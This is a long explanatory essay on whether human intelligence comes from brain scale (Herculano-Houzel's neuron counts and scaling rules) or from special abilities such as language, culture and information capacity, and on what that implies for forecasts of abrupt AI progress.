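# Scale or special design: what explains human intelligence, and what it implies for sudden jumps in AI

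## The gap between humans and chimpanzees, and why it is used to forecast AI

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. The human lineage split from theirs roughly six to eight million years ago. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and only humans have writing, medicine, power stations and nuclear weapons. Biologists, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about what explains the difference. Some think the human brain is simply a larger version of the ordinary primate brain. Others think humans gained something new, such as language, a culture that accumulates, or particular circuits and genes.

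People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) argue over the same question. If tripling the size of the brain was enough to turn an ape into a species that does science, making an AI system a few times larger might one day produce a similar jump. If the cause was something else, human evolution has different implications for AI, or may have none.

### The basic facts

The date when humans and chimpanzees split is uncertain by millions of years. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, compared near-complete genomes of six ape species with the human one and put the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Older estimates tend to be higher. *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists published dates from about 5 million to 10.6 million years ago, and *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*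 gives six to eight million.

The common ancestor is extinct, so the chimpanzee stands in for it, although the chimpanzee's line has been evolving for just as long as ours. For brain size, this seems fair. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins (the species on the human side of the split) had brains of around 350 cubic centimetres, somewhat smaller than those of today's great apes. Most of the growth came late. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a cranial capacity of 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, a hominin of about three million years ago, and 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, an adult human brain weighs 1,400 grams on average and is three to four times as large as a great ape's.

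Brain size does not closely track skill, even within the human family. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres.

The difference in power is far more than threefold on any measure people have used. A chimpanzee tool kit has about 20 types of tool. Humans, on foot and in vehicles, now account for more movement of living mass than all other land animals combined (*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*).

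### Three gaps under one name

"The gap" can mean the difference between what one human and one chimpanzee can work out alone. This individual gap is smaller than most people would guess, at least in childhood. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, review the task of bending a wire into a hook, which a crow has solved. Children who must make a tool by themselves do not seem to outperform other flexible tool-using species until they are eight or nine.

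On other tasks, humans do better from an early age. In the trap task, food lies in a tube or box with a hole in the middle, and pushing it the wrong way drops it into a trap. Apes, capuchin monkeys, members of the crow family and children all learn to push the right way. When experimenters then move the trap, so that it may no longer be in the way, most chimpanzees and crows fail to adjust, while preschool children usually succeed. But preschoolers have already had years of talk and instruction from adults, so even this result is not a clean measure of unaided ability.

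"Gap" can also mean a learning gap, the difference in what humans and chimpanzees can do after learning from others. Two-year-old children quickly learn to use a tool by watching someone else. Washoe, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught American Sign Language, learned over 300 signs, while a high-school graduate knows up to 60,000 words. Much of human competence comes from learning from others, which is easiest to see when that learning is missing. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* retells the story of Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across the Australian desert, in which advanced technology and long exposure to the desert did not help the party. Its members had ordinary human brains but lacked the knowledge that people born in that desert learned from their elders.

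Finally, there is the species gap, the difference in what whole populations achieve over many generations. The central idea is cumulative culture, knowledge and techniques that improve from one generation to the next until no single person could have invented them. Even the paper clip came after a series of worse versions. Individual brilliance may matter little to this process. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that a population with fairly weak individual intelligence can, over many generations, produce things that no lone genius could devise.

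The species gap and the individual gap can change independently. Mean human brain volume peaked at 1,499 millilitres in the late Palaeolithic. Farming, cities and spaceflight all came afterwards, so the species gap widened enormously while the average brain got slightly smaller. The research group AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the board) that it is unclear whether humans owe their success to vastly better individual minds, and that group intelligence, through innovations such as language, might account for it. Inferring the power of a single larger brain from the moon landing confuses the species gap with the individual one.

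### Scale and architecture

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons across junctions called synapses, and sends its own signal when the incoming ones are strong enough. Learning consists largely of changes in the strength of synapses. The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, which in humans handles much of perception, planning and language. Researchers often use the number of neurons in it as a rough measure of a species' mental capacity.

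Today's leading AI models are artificial neural networks, programs that loosely imitate this arrangement. A model contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them set how strongly one part of the network influences another, so a parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, compares each output with the desired one, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The examples are called training data, and for a language model they are mostly text that people wrote. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

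*Scale* is the amount of a resource in a learning system, such as neurons and synapses in a brain, or parameters, data and computation in an AI model. *Architecture* is how the system is wired and how it learns, apart from its size. The language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. OpenAI kept nearly the same design, so this was a change of scale. A new rule for passing information between the parts of a network, at the same size, would be a change of architecture.

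Biological changes are harder to classify as scale or architecture. Tripling the size of a primate brain without changing its plan is a change in scale, while adding a new bundle of connections is a change in architecture. Language and culture fit these categories less well, because their most obvious effect is on the experience a brain learns from. The closest counterpart in AI is the amount and quality of training data.

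### Measuring a jump

Words such as "sudden" are of little use until someone attaches a number to them. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a discontinuity is progress far above what one would have expected from the past trend, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. Suppose that a measure stood at $y_0$ at time $t_0$, had been rising by $r$ a year, and reaches $y_1$ at time $t_1$. For a straight-line trend, the size of the discontinuity in years is

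$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate it skips. In its example, the record was 600 units five years ago, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new development takes the record to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at that rate but arrived in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counts jumps of ten to a hundred years as moderate and anything bigger as large.

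Its example from AI is computer chess. AI Impacts plotted the ratings of the best programs and saw a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. *Historic trends in chess AI*, the group's case study of ratings from the same Swedish testing association, instead reports a four-year jump in 2008. It attributes part of that jump to faster computers, which the association introduced at the same time as a stronger program. The two figures are close, but the size of a jump depends heavily on who draws the trend line, and AI Impacts acknowledges using judgment to draw it. Both jumps are smaller than the ten years of progress needed to count as moderate.

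Large jumps do happen. AI Impacts examined 38 trends that it had picked because they looked likely to contain jumps. It found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

The group excludes cases in which a measure goes from zero to something. The first scooter of a given brand, for example, counts as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, which is uninformative. Similarly, in human evolution, the number of species that practise science went from zero to one, and a forecaster can learn almost nothing from how abrupt that change was.

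### One history, smooth and abrupt

Progress on a given measure is smooth if it follows its past trend and abrupt if it rises sharply above it. The same technology can be abrupt on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons raised the energy that an explosive releases per unit of weight by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the previous rate. But AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence was weak.

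Progress in chess also looks gradual or sudden depending on how it is measured. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to a superhuman one, and their ratings rose fairly regularly. But no machine beat the reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament conditions until May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

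Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but the effects people care about depend on a threshold that the AI crosses only in the later one.

Human prehistory may be a real example. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed the cranial capacities of 285 fossil hominins, allowing for body mass. They ran their models on a thousand versions of the family tree to account for uncertainty about which species descended from which. Relative brain size grew gradually within species rather than in a single leap, and it grew faster in the more recent species.

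Stone tools give a different curve. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, estimated how complex toolmaking was by counting the steps in each manufacturing sequence. For a baseline they used the tools of nonhuman primates, the work of inexperienced human toolmakers, and random flaking. The counts, which ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports, are these:

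| Period | Steps per sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 (within the baseline) |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 (slightly above it) |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The number of steps barely changed for 2.7 million years, while brains in the lineage were growing for much of that time, and then the maximum more than doubled.

The contrast between brains and tools is less clear than it looks, because researchers dispute whether brain size grew smoothly. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies and found two phases of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long period of little change. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also describes repeated periods of little change. If these papers are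 right, brains began to grow again at about the time when tools became more complicated, so the histories of brains and tools are more alike. Püschel and colleagues reply that earlier work confused change within a species with differences between species. Even if brains did grow in phases, each phase lasted half a million years or more.

Whether the change looks abrupt also depends on what one counts. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the systematic making of bone tools to 1.5 million years ago, definite use of fire to 780,000 years ago, and wooden structures and spears to at least 400,000 years ago. The record looks more like a slow accumulation if one counts kinds of technology. It is also sparse, and Key warns that archaeological sites very rarely capture the full span of any practice.

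### From apes to AI

Arguments that use the human case to forecast AI nearly all have the same form:

1. Some factor explains why humans outdid their relatives.
2. AI development has a counterpart of that factor.
3. So AI will improve, as the counterpart changes, in the way that human ability did.

In one version of the argument, brain size explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees, computing hardware is the AI counterpart of brain size, and modest increases in hardware will therefore bring disproportionate gains. AI Impacts calls this the "brain scaling" argument and judges it weak. Any step in an argument of this form can fail. The factor may explain the gap between species but not the gap between individuals. AI may have had plenty of its counterpart from the start. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because engineers choose what to improve and evolution does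 not. This last point is central to a long dispute between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

Some forecasters use the comparison to estimate a date or a quantity. An Astral Codex Ten post, for example, maps evolutionary history since 500 million years ago onto AI history since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. The comparison is forced, as the post says, because nothing links the two timescales.

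Davidson uses brain comparisons more carefully in a forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The forecast estimates how much effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) must increase to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do nearly all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that the brains of less and more able people differ by less than a factor of ten in size and neuron number, which suggests that the required increase is small. Other evidence suggests that it is large. Davidson's estimate ranges from a factor of ten to a factor of a billion, with the most weight near ten thousand, so the evidence from brains is one weak input among several.

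There are five main candidates for the first line of the argument, and which one belongs there is an open question. The first is that humans have an ordinary primate brain with more neurons in the cortex. The second, which is related, is greater information capacity, meaning how much a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. This would have turned a difference of degree into one of kind. The third is language, which lets people combine ideas without limit and pass them on. The fourth is accumulated culture, with the individual brain serving chiefly as a good device for learning from other people. The fifth is specialised circuits, genes found only in humans, and the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex, which has a role in planning and abstract thought.

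The candidate explanations are compatible. Laland and Seed conclude that no uniquely human trait explains human cognition by itself, and that human proficiency comes from many strong abilities reinforcing each other. If they are right, the first line of the argument must include a combination of factors, and a forecaster would have to find AI counterparts for each factor and for how the factors interact.

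## More neurons: the human brain as an enlarged primate brain

The simplest explanation of the gap is that humans have an ordinary primate brain with more neurons in it. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, its main advocate, argues that primates fit many more neurons into a given weight of brain than rodents do, and probably more than elephants and whales do. Humans have the largest brain of any primate, so an ordinary primate design gives them an exceptional number of neurons.

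Brain weight alone cannot explain why humans are more intelligent than other animals. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. Herculano-Houzel points out in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 grams, yet behave very differently. Researchers traditionally addressed this problem with the encephalization quotient, an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. Humans score between 7 and 8, the highest of any mammal, while the African elephant scores 1.3.

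Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, gives two reasons to distrust the quotient. Capuchin monkeys score much higher than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. The expected brain mass also depends on which species are included in the calculation. In her sample of primates, the human brain is within 10% of the size expected for a human body. She suspects that gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions, because their bodies are unusually large for their brains. She proposes comparing species by their number of neurons, regardless of body size.

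### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

According to *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), people believed for half a century that the human brain had about 100 billion neurons. When Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists about such figures in 2007, most thought the matter was settled, but none could name the original study. In stereology, the standard counting method, researchers cut tissue into thin slices, count the cells in small samples and scale up the result. This is hard for a whole brain because neurons are much denser in some places than in others.

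Herculano-Houzel and Lent's method, the isotropic fractionator, gets rid of this unevenness by turning the brain into a uniform liquid. Herculano-Houzel (2014), in *The Isotropic Fractionator*, describes the procedure:

1. Soak the brain in a preservative for at least two weeks, which toughens the nuclei of its cells.
2. Cut it into parts, such as the cortex and the cerebellum (a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement), and weigh them.
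3. Grind each part in a detergent solution. The detergent dissolves the outer membranes of the cells but leaves the nuclei whole.
4. Stain the nuclei with a dye that glows blue, dilute the liquid to a known volume, and shake it until the nuclei spread evenly.
5. Count the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope.
6. Add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein present in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other brain cells. Examine at least 500 nuclei to find what fraction are neurons.

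If the samples contain $c$ nuclei on average in 0.0001 millilitres, the total volume is $V$ millilitres, and a fraction $p$ of the nuclei carry NeuN, the number of neurons is

$$N = 10{,}000 \times c \times V \times p.$$

For example, 60 nuclei per sample, 40 millilitres of liquid and a neuron fraction of one half would give 12 million neurons.

The method assumes that every brain cell has exactly one nucleus. Estimates for the same structure vary by less than 10%, and two independent groups that compared the method with stereology got similar results. The antibody misses a few kinds of neuron, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. A bigger limitation for the question of human intelligence is that grinding up a brain destroys all evidence of how its neurons were connected, so the method measures scale but provides almost no information about architecture.

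### The scaling rules

With these counts, Herculano-Houzel's group could work out how brain mass grows with the number of neurons. Within each group of mammals the relationship is close to a power law,

$$M = kN^{a},$$

where $M$ is the mass, $N$ is the number of neurons, and $k$ and $a$ are constants for that group. This is a cellular scaling rule. The exponent $a$ is what matters most. If it is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the mass. If it is larger than 1, the brain gains mass faster than it gains neurons. The 2009 paper gives these exponents:

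| Structure | Rodents | Insectivores (moles and shrews) | Primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1.550 | 1.016 | 1.056 |
| Cortex | 1.744 | 1.520 | 1.077 |
| Cerebellum | 1.372 | 1.028 | 0.990 |

If a rodent brain has ten times as many neurons as another, its mass is greater by a factor of $10^{1.55}$, or about 35. Between primate brains, the factor is $10^{1.056}$, or about 11. The factors differ because rodent neurons, counting all their branches, get bigger as they become more numerous, while primate neurons stay about the same size.

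The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. The capuchin monkey's brain weighs only 52 grams but has 3.7 billion neurons, and its cortex has about four times as many as the capybara's. A rodent brain of human size, 1.5 kilograms, would have only 12 billion neurons, and one with as many neurons as a human's would weigh 35 kilograms.

Herculano-Houzel's account therefore combines scale with design. Tight packing is a feature of the primate design, which long predates humans. She claims that, given this design, the step from ape to human consisted mostly of adding neurons. She also offers an explanation for why only one primate took that step. According to Muehlhauser's interview *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, she thinks that our ancestors could not have fed so many neurons without a major change in diet, and that cooking provided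 it.

As a primate brain grows by this rule, its wiring becomes somewhat more local, without any special human change. If every cortical neuron kept its share of long-distance connections, the volume of the cortex would have to grow as $N^{4/3}$. Primates avoid this because the number of neurons that send fibres into the white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, grows only as about $N^{0.84}$. Doubling the neurons in a primate cortex therefore lowers the share with long-distance connections by about a tenth.

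### Does the human brain fit the rule?

The primate rule comes from other species, so the human brain can serve as a test of it. Herculano-Houzel's group counted the cells in the brains of four men, which weighed 1.5 kilograms on average, and compared them with the prediction for a generic primate brain of that weight:

| | Predicted | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 93 billion | 86 billion |
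| Other cells in the whole brain | 112 billion | 85 billion |
| Mass of the cortex | 1,412 g | 1,233 g |
| Neurons in the cortex | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Mass of the cerebellum | 121 g | 154 g |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The prediction is only about 8% too high for the whole brain, but it is poor for the cortex. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, 36% fewer than the predicted 25 billion, though Herculano-Houzel calls it "slightly below expectations". Part of the shortfall arises because the human cortex is lighter than predicted. Applying the primate exponent to its actual mass lowers the prediction to about 22 billion, which is still well above the count.

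Some of the error may lie in the prediction. The group fitted a separate rule to each part of the brain, and at human size the predicted cortex and cerebellum together weigh 1,533 grams, more than the whole 1,500-gram brain. Extending a rule far beyond the animals it came from magnifies any small error in its exponent.

Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser that "linearly scaled-up" refers only to the relationship between the mass of a brain structure and its number of neurons, which she finds to be constant across primates. Some regions can still grow more than others, although the prefrontal cortex holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). The human cortex as a whole makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other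 mammals.

Humans have, if anything, fewer cortical neurons than expected for a primate with such a large brain. This shortfall doesn't fit the theory well, but it doesn't support the idea that humans evolved an unusually neuron-rich cortex either. It also makes the gap between humans and chimpanzees harder to explain by neurons alone. By the primate rule, a brain three times as heavy should have about 2.8 times as many neurons. But in *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) put the chimpanzee cortex at about 8 billion neurons and the gorilla and orangutan cortices at about 9 billion. If these figures, which are estimates rather than direct counts, are right, humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as these apes.

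### The dispute over 86 billion

The famous figure of 86 billion rests on those four men, who were 50, 51, 54 and 71 years old. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked how much one can learn from so few brains. The standard way to express the uncertainty in an average is a 95% confidence interval,

$$\bar{x} \pm t^{*}\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the sample average, $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is the number of brains and $t^{*}$ is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. Here the average is 86.1 billion, the standard deviation is 8.1 billion, and $t^{*}$ is 3.182. The interval runs from 73 to 99 billion.

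Goriely found only one other study of the whole human brain, from Lent's laboratory. It used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 who had no cognitive impairment. They averaged 67 billion neurons, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion, which barely meets the other study's interval.

No one has a good explanation for the difference. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against 1,291, and scaling up the women's average neuron count in proportion would bring it to about 79 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. The women were also older, although researchers now think the cortex loses few neurons in normal ageing. Goriely raises the possibility that one or both laboratories made unnoticed systematic errors.

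Lent (2025) defends the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He responds to criticism of the small samples by stressing how difficult it is to work with human brains after death, and also recommends caution in using such estimates. Christopher von Bartheld, another cell-counting researcher, also replied. According to the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he agreed that it would be absurd to claim that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but thought rough estimates and ranges were still useful.

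Goriely is right about the statistics, but the dispute weakens some of Herculano-Houzel's claims more than others. All nine brains had between 62 and 95 billion neurons, at least five times the 12 billion predicted for a rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms, so the advantage of the primate design still holds. The claim that humans fit the primate rule is less secure. The predicted 93 billion lies within the men's interval, but applying the same rule to the women's average brain weight gives about 81 billion, well above the women's interval.

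Counts of neurons in the cortex vary even more, by about a factor of two. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies, with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion. The highest would remove much of the shortfall against the primate rule, while the lowest would leave humans only slightly ahead of the estimate for chimpanzees. This variation matters because the argument depends on the cortex more than on any other part of the brain.

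### Neuron number as a predictor of ability

To show that neurons explain intelligence, we need evidence that species with more neurons are also more capable, not just an exact count. The main evidence from primates is a 2007 meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues, which Herculano-Houzel cites. It found that a species' overall brain size predicted its cognitive ability better than its encephalization quotient did. But the meta-analysis compared brain sizes, not neuron counts. Because the two increase almost in proportion among primates, the result cannot show which of them matters.

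Comparing different groups of mammals can separate the effect of brain size from that of neuron number. Monkeys have far smaller brains than cows and horses, and capuchins have smaller brains than capybaras, yet the monkeys seem much more flexible and inventive. The capuchin has more neurons than the capybara, so in that pair neuron number matches the apparent difference in ability and brain size does not. The evidence on ability is weaker, because Herculano-Houzel describes the superiority of monkeys over hoofed animals as "anecdotally evident", which is probably true but is not based on test scores.

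The elephant brain was a harder test of the theory. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser that she had expected it to have fewer neurons than the human brain. Her group then cut half of one African elephant's brain into 381 pieces, counted the cells in them and doubled the result. They estimated that the whole brain had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, though it was twice as heavy as a human's.

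Herculano-Houzel and colleagues take this as support for the view that cortical neurons matter most. It fits less well with their earlier proposal that ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, since by that measure elephants should far outdo us. They speculate that the extra neurons in the cerebellum control the trunk. This is plausible, but they made this exception for elephants after seeing the result, which came from a single animal. The cortical count was roughly what the 2009 paper had led them to expect. That paper had predicted 3 billion cortical neurons if elephants followed the rodent rule and 62 billion if they followed the primate rule, and had judged the rodent rule closer to the truth.

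The same paper predicted neuron counts for the false killer whale, whose brain weighs 3.65 kilograms. The rodent rule gives 21 billion neurons in the whole brain and 3 billion in the cortex, while the primate rule gives 212 billion and 55 billion. Herculano-Houzel thought that whales, too, were probably closer to the rodent rule. Because these figures are predictions rather than actual counts, they cannot show whether whales support the theory.

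Birds are another useful comparison because their brains lack a mammal-style cortex. Researchers instead count neurons in the telencephalon, the front division of the brain, which in mammals includes the cortex. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, note that birds of the group that includes crows and parrots have vastly more neurons than reptiles of the same body mass. They also discuss a study by Sol and colleagues, which found that wild bird species with more neurons more often invented new ways to feed. But neuron number relative to body size mattered as well as the absolute number, and it is unclear whether the result extends to other animals or abilities.

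Caspar and colleagues nevertheless criticize the neuron-count theory. Their dispute with Herculano-Houzel began after she estimated neuron counts for extinct species from the size of their brain cavities in 2023 and suggested that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important mental abilities with monkeys and apes. Caspar and colleagues objected in 2024 and repeated the objection in their later paper. They accept that neuron counts correlate with some kinds of cognitive performance, but they think the correlation is too noisy to infer an animal's abilities from its count, and that neuron number is only one of many things that matter. They consider the evidence ambiguous even among primates, the most thoroughly studied group.

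They also point out that bigger animals tend to have more neurons. Body mass accounts for about 90% of the variation in telencephalic neuron number among primates and about 88% among parrots and songbirds. Humans and ravens both have about as many neurons as their body mass predicts. This close relationship suggests that neurons don't serve only intelligence, and that some presumably do work that a larger body requires.

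This is a good reason not to rank all animals by their neuron counts, but it does less to explain the gap between humans and apes. The 90% figure covers primates of widely different sizes, and across that range a twofold difference between two species is easy to miss. Gorillas are heavier than humans but, by the estimates above, have about half as many cortical neurons, so body size doesn't explain why humans have more.

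Herculano-Houzel expects ability to grow much faster than the number of neurons, perhaps with thresholds, because neurons work in combination. Without some such effect, the twofold difference in cortical neurons looks too small to explain the difference in ability that her theory attributes to it.

### Differences between people

It does not follow that people with bigger brains or more neurons are cleverer, and Herculano-Houzel explicitly warns against this inference. Brain size varies by a factor of about 100,000 across mammals but only by 10 to 50% within a species. A rough relationship between neurons and ability can be visible across mammals despite a lot of noise, but within a species, differences in connections, genes and experience can easily hide it.

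Brain size may also vary for different reasons within a species than between species. Between primate species, a larger brain almost always means more neurons. Within a species, it may mean larger cells, more connections or more cells of other kinds. In preliminary data from rats of the same age, Herculano-Houzel found no correlation between brain size and neuron number. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* compared groups of fish raised in different growth conditions. Groups of bigger fish had bigger brains and more neurons, but this relationship did not hold among fish within a group.

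Breeding experiments give mixed results. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* found that selecting animals for brain size also changed their number of neurons. Caspar and colleagues report that guppies bred for different brain sizes showed the expected link between neurons and performance, but that a study of laboratory mice found none. They also report some evidence of a moderate effect in humans, but it relies on indirect measures of neuron number, and the effect differs markedly between men and women. Herculano-Houzel cites a study that found no significant correlation between brain size and general cognitive ability within families.

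The range among individual people is also a problem for the theory. Researchers have counted the neurons in the whole brains of nine people without cognitive impairment, and the highest count was about one and a half times the lowest. The range is wider in the cortex, where one of the three studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found between 7.2 and 14.4 billion neurons. The lowest of those counts is below the 8 billion estimated for a chimpanzee. Measurement error may account for much of this, and the chimpanzee figure is uncertain too. But if the counts are even roughly right, a person can have about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee and still have a human mind.

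## More capacity: how a difference of degree could become one of kind

Neuron counts alone do not explain how extra neurons would change what a mind can do. If humans have twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, one might expect them to think faster, but not to develop grammar and algebra. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, try to explain how this could happen. They argue that humans evolved a greater information capacity, which lets them store more information and share it faster between systems such as memory and attention. They think one general increase, which they put at a doubling, is enough to account for what is distinctive about human thought.

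Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that the increase in capacity was genetic and came from more neurons, packed more densely, in the cortex. The claim about density fits Herculano-Houzel's counts poorly, since she found fewer neurons per gram of human cortex than the primate rule predicts. The number of neurons is therefore a safer basis for the theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences within a species, so they don't have to explain people with unusually few neurons. But that leaves open what besides neurons determines a person's capacity.

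### The case against silver bullets

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one specific ability, such as theory of mind (understanding that others have beliefs and goals), reasoning about relations, or recursion (building a phrase out of smaller phrases). They object that an innate gift for grammar would do little to explain mathematics or toolmaking. Children also have to learn most of the skills that set humans apart. And researchers have each tended to pick the ability they study, but they cannot all be right that theirs is the one that matters.

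One could reply that humans evolved several special abilities. Cantlon and Piantadosi dismiss this explanation as unprincipled because a theorist can add a new adaptation for every new difference. That makes the theory hard to refute, but it isn't evidence that the theory is wrong. Laland and Seed's view that many strong abilities reinforce one another is a theory of this kind, and it may still be true.

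Their argument about confounding is stronger. Any test of grammar or theory of mind also requires memory and attention. If humans are better at those too, a test that children pass and chimpanzees fail cannot show which ability made the difference.

### Partial success in other species

If the human advantage is one of degree, other species should partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, and they often do. In one study of imitation, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching, but only three- and four-year-old children copied the three-stage solutions.

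A similar pattern appears in reasoning about relations between relations, such as seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. Children under five often fail such tasks, but do better when given a word for the relation, such as "same". Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" also do better, and crows have passed a simpler version without tokens.

In another experiment, researchers taught sequences of symbols to American adults and children, Amazonian adults and macaques, then tested them on new combinations. All the human groups tended to treat the sequences as nested, like brackets within brackets. Macaques did so only after extra training. Children with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, were more likely to use the nested strategy.

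These results count against any theory that other animals lack the relevant ability altogether. They are weaker evidence for the capacity theory over its other rivals, because almost any account of gradual evolution allows for simpler versions of human abilities in our relatives. The capacity theory also does not predict how well each species should do.

### Gaps on simple tasks

The theory also implies that humans should do better than other animals on simple tasks that have nothing to do with language or social life. In oddity learning, an animal sees three objects, two of them alike, and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. The younger children's figure is about an eleventh of the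 chimpanzees', although Cantlon and Piantadosi describe it as a fifth.

They collect many other comparisons, including these:

| Measure | Other species | Humans | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials to learn the oddity rule | Chimpanzees: 2,208 | Ages 3 to 5: 203 | 11 times |
| Trials to tell tone sequences apart | Macaques: 400 | 30 | 13 times |
| Longest sequence of locations recalled above chance | Baboons: 4 items | 6 items | 1.5 times |
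| Rate at which memory of a list fades | Monkeys | A third of the monkeys' rate | 3 times |
| Estimated store of long-term memories | Baboons | 50 times the baboons' | 50 times |

Humans are ahead on every row, as the theory requires. But their advantage ranges from 1.5 to 50, and none of these figures translates directly into a doubling of capacity. The baboon comparison also involves more than storage, because the humans appear to have remembered the distances between locations as well as the locations.

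Chimpanzees can come close to humans on some memory tasks. In one experiment, numerals flashed on a touchscreen for less than a second, and participants then had to press their locations in order. With five numerals, chimpanzees generally performed within the human range. With six, they were 65% accurate and humans 80%. The chimpanzees had first practised for a year, in four 50-trial sessions a week, or roughly 10,000 trials in total. The result shows how far training can narrow a gap, which makes it harder to interpret comparisons of untrained participants as measurements of innate capacity.

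### What learning speed measures

A slow learner may have a poor memory or may not have understood the task. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, tried to tell these apart. An experimenter dropped two things, one after the other, into an opaque tube. If a ball of paper towel went in first and a reward second, the towel stopped the reward from falling out of reach, and the participant could get it by pointing to the tube. After any other sequence, the tube held no reward, and the participant was better off choosing a smaller reward from a box.

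In one condition, the experimenter tipped out the tube, so the order of the objects had a visible physical effect. In the other, the reward came from a separate box, and the order predicted it just as well but for no apparent reason. Children chose correctly in 78% of trials in the first condition and only 52% in the second. For adults, the figures were 81% and 69%. Children did as well without the physical connection as with it only at age 11.

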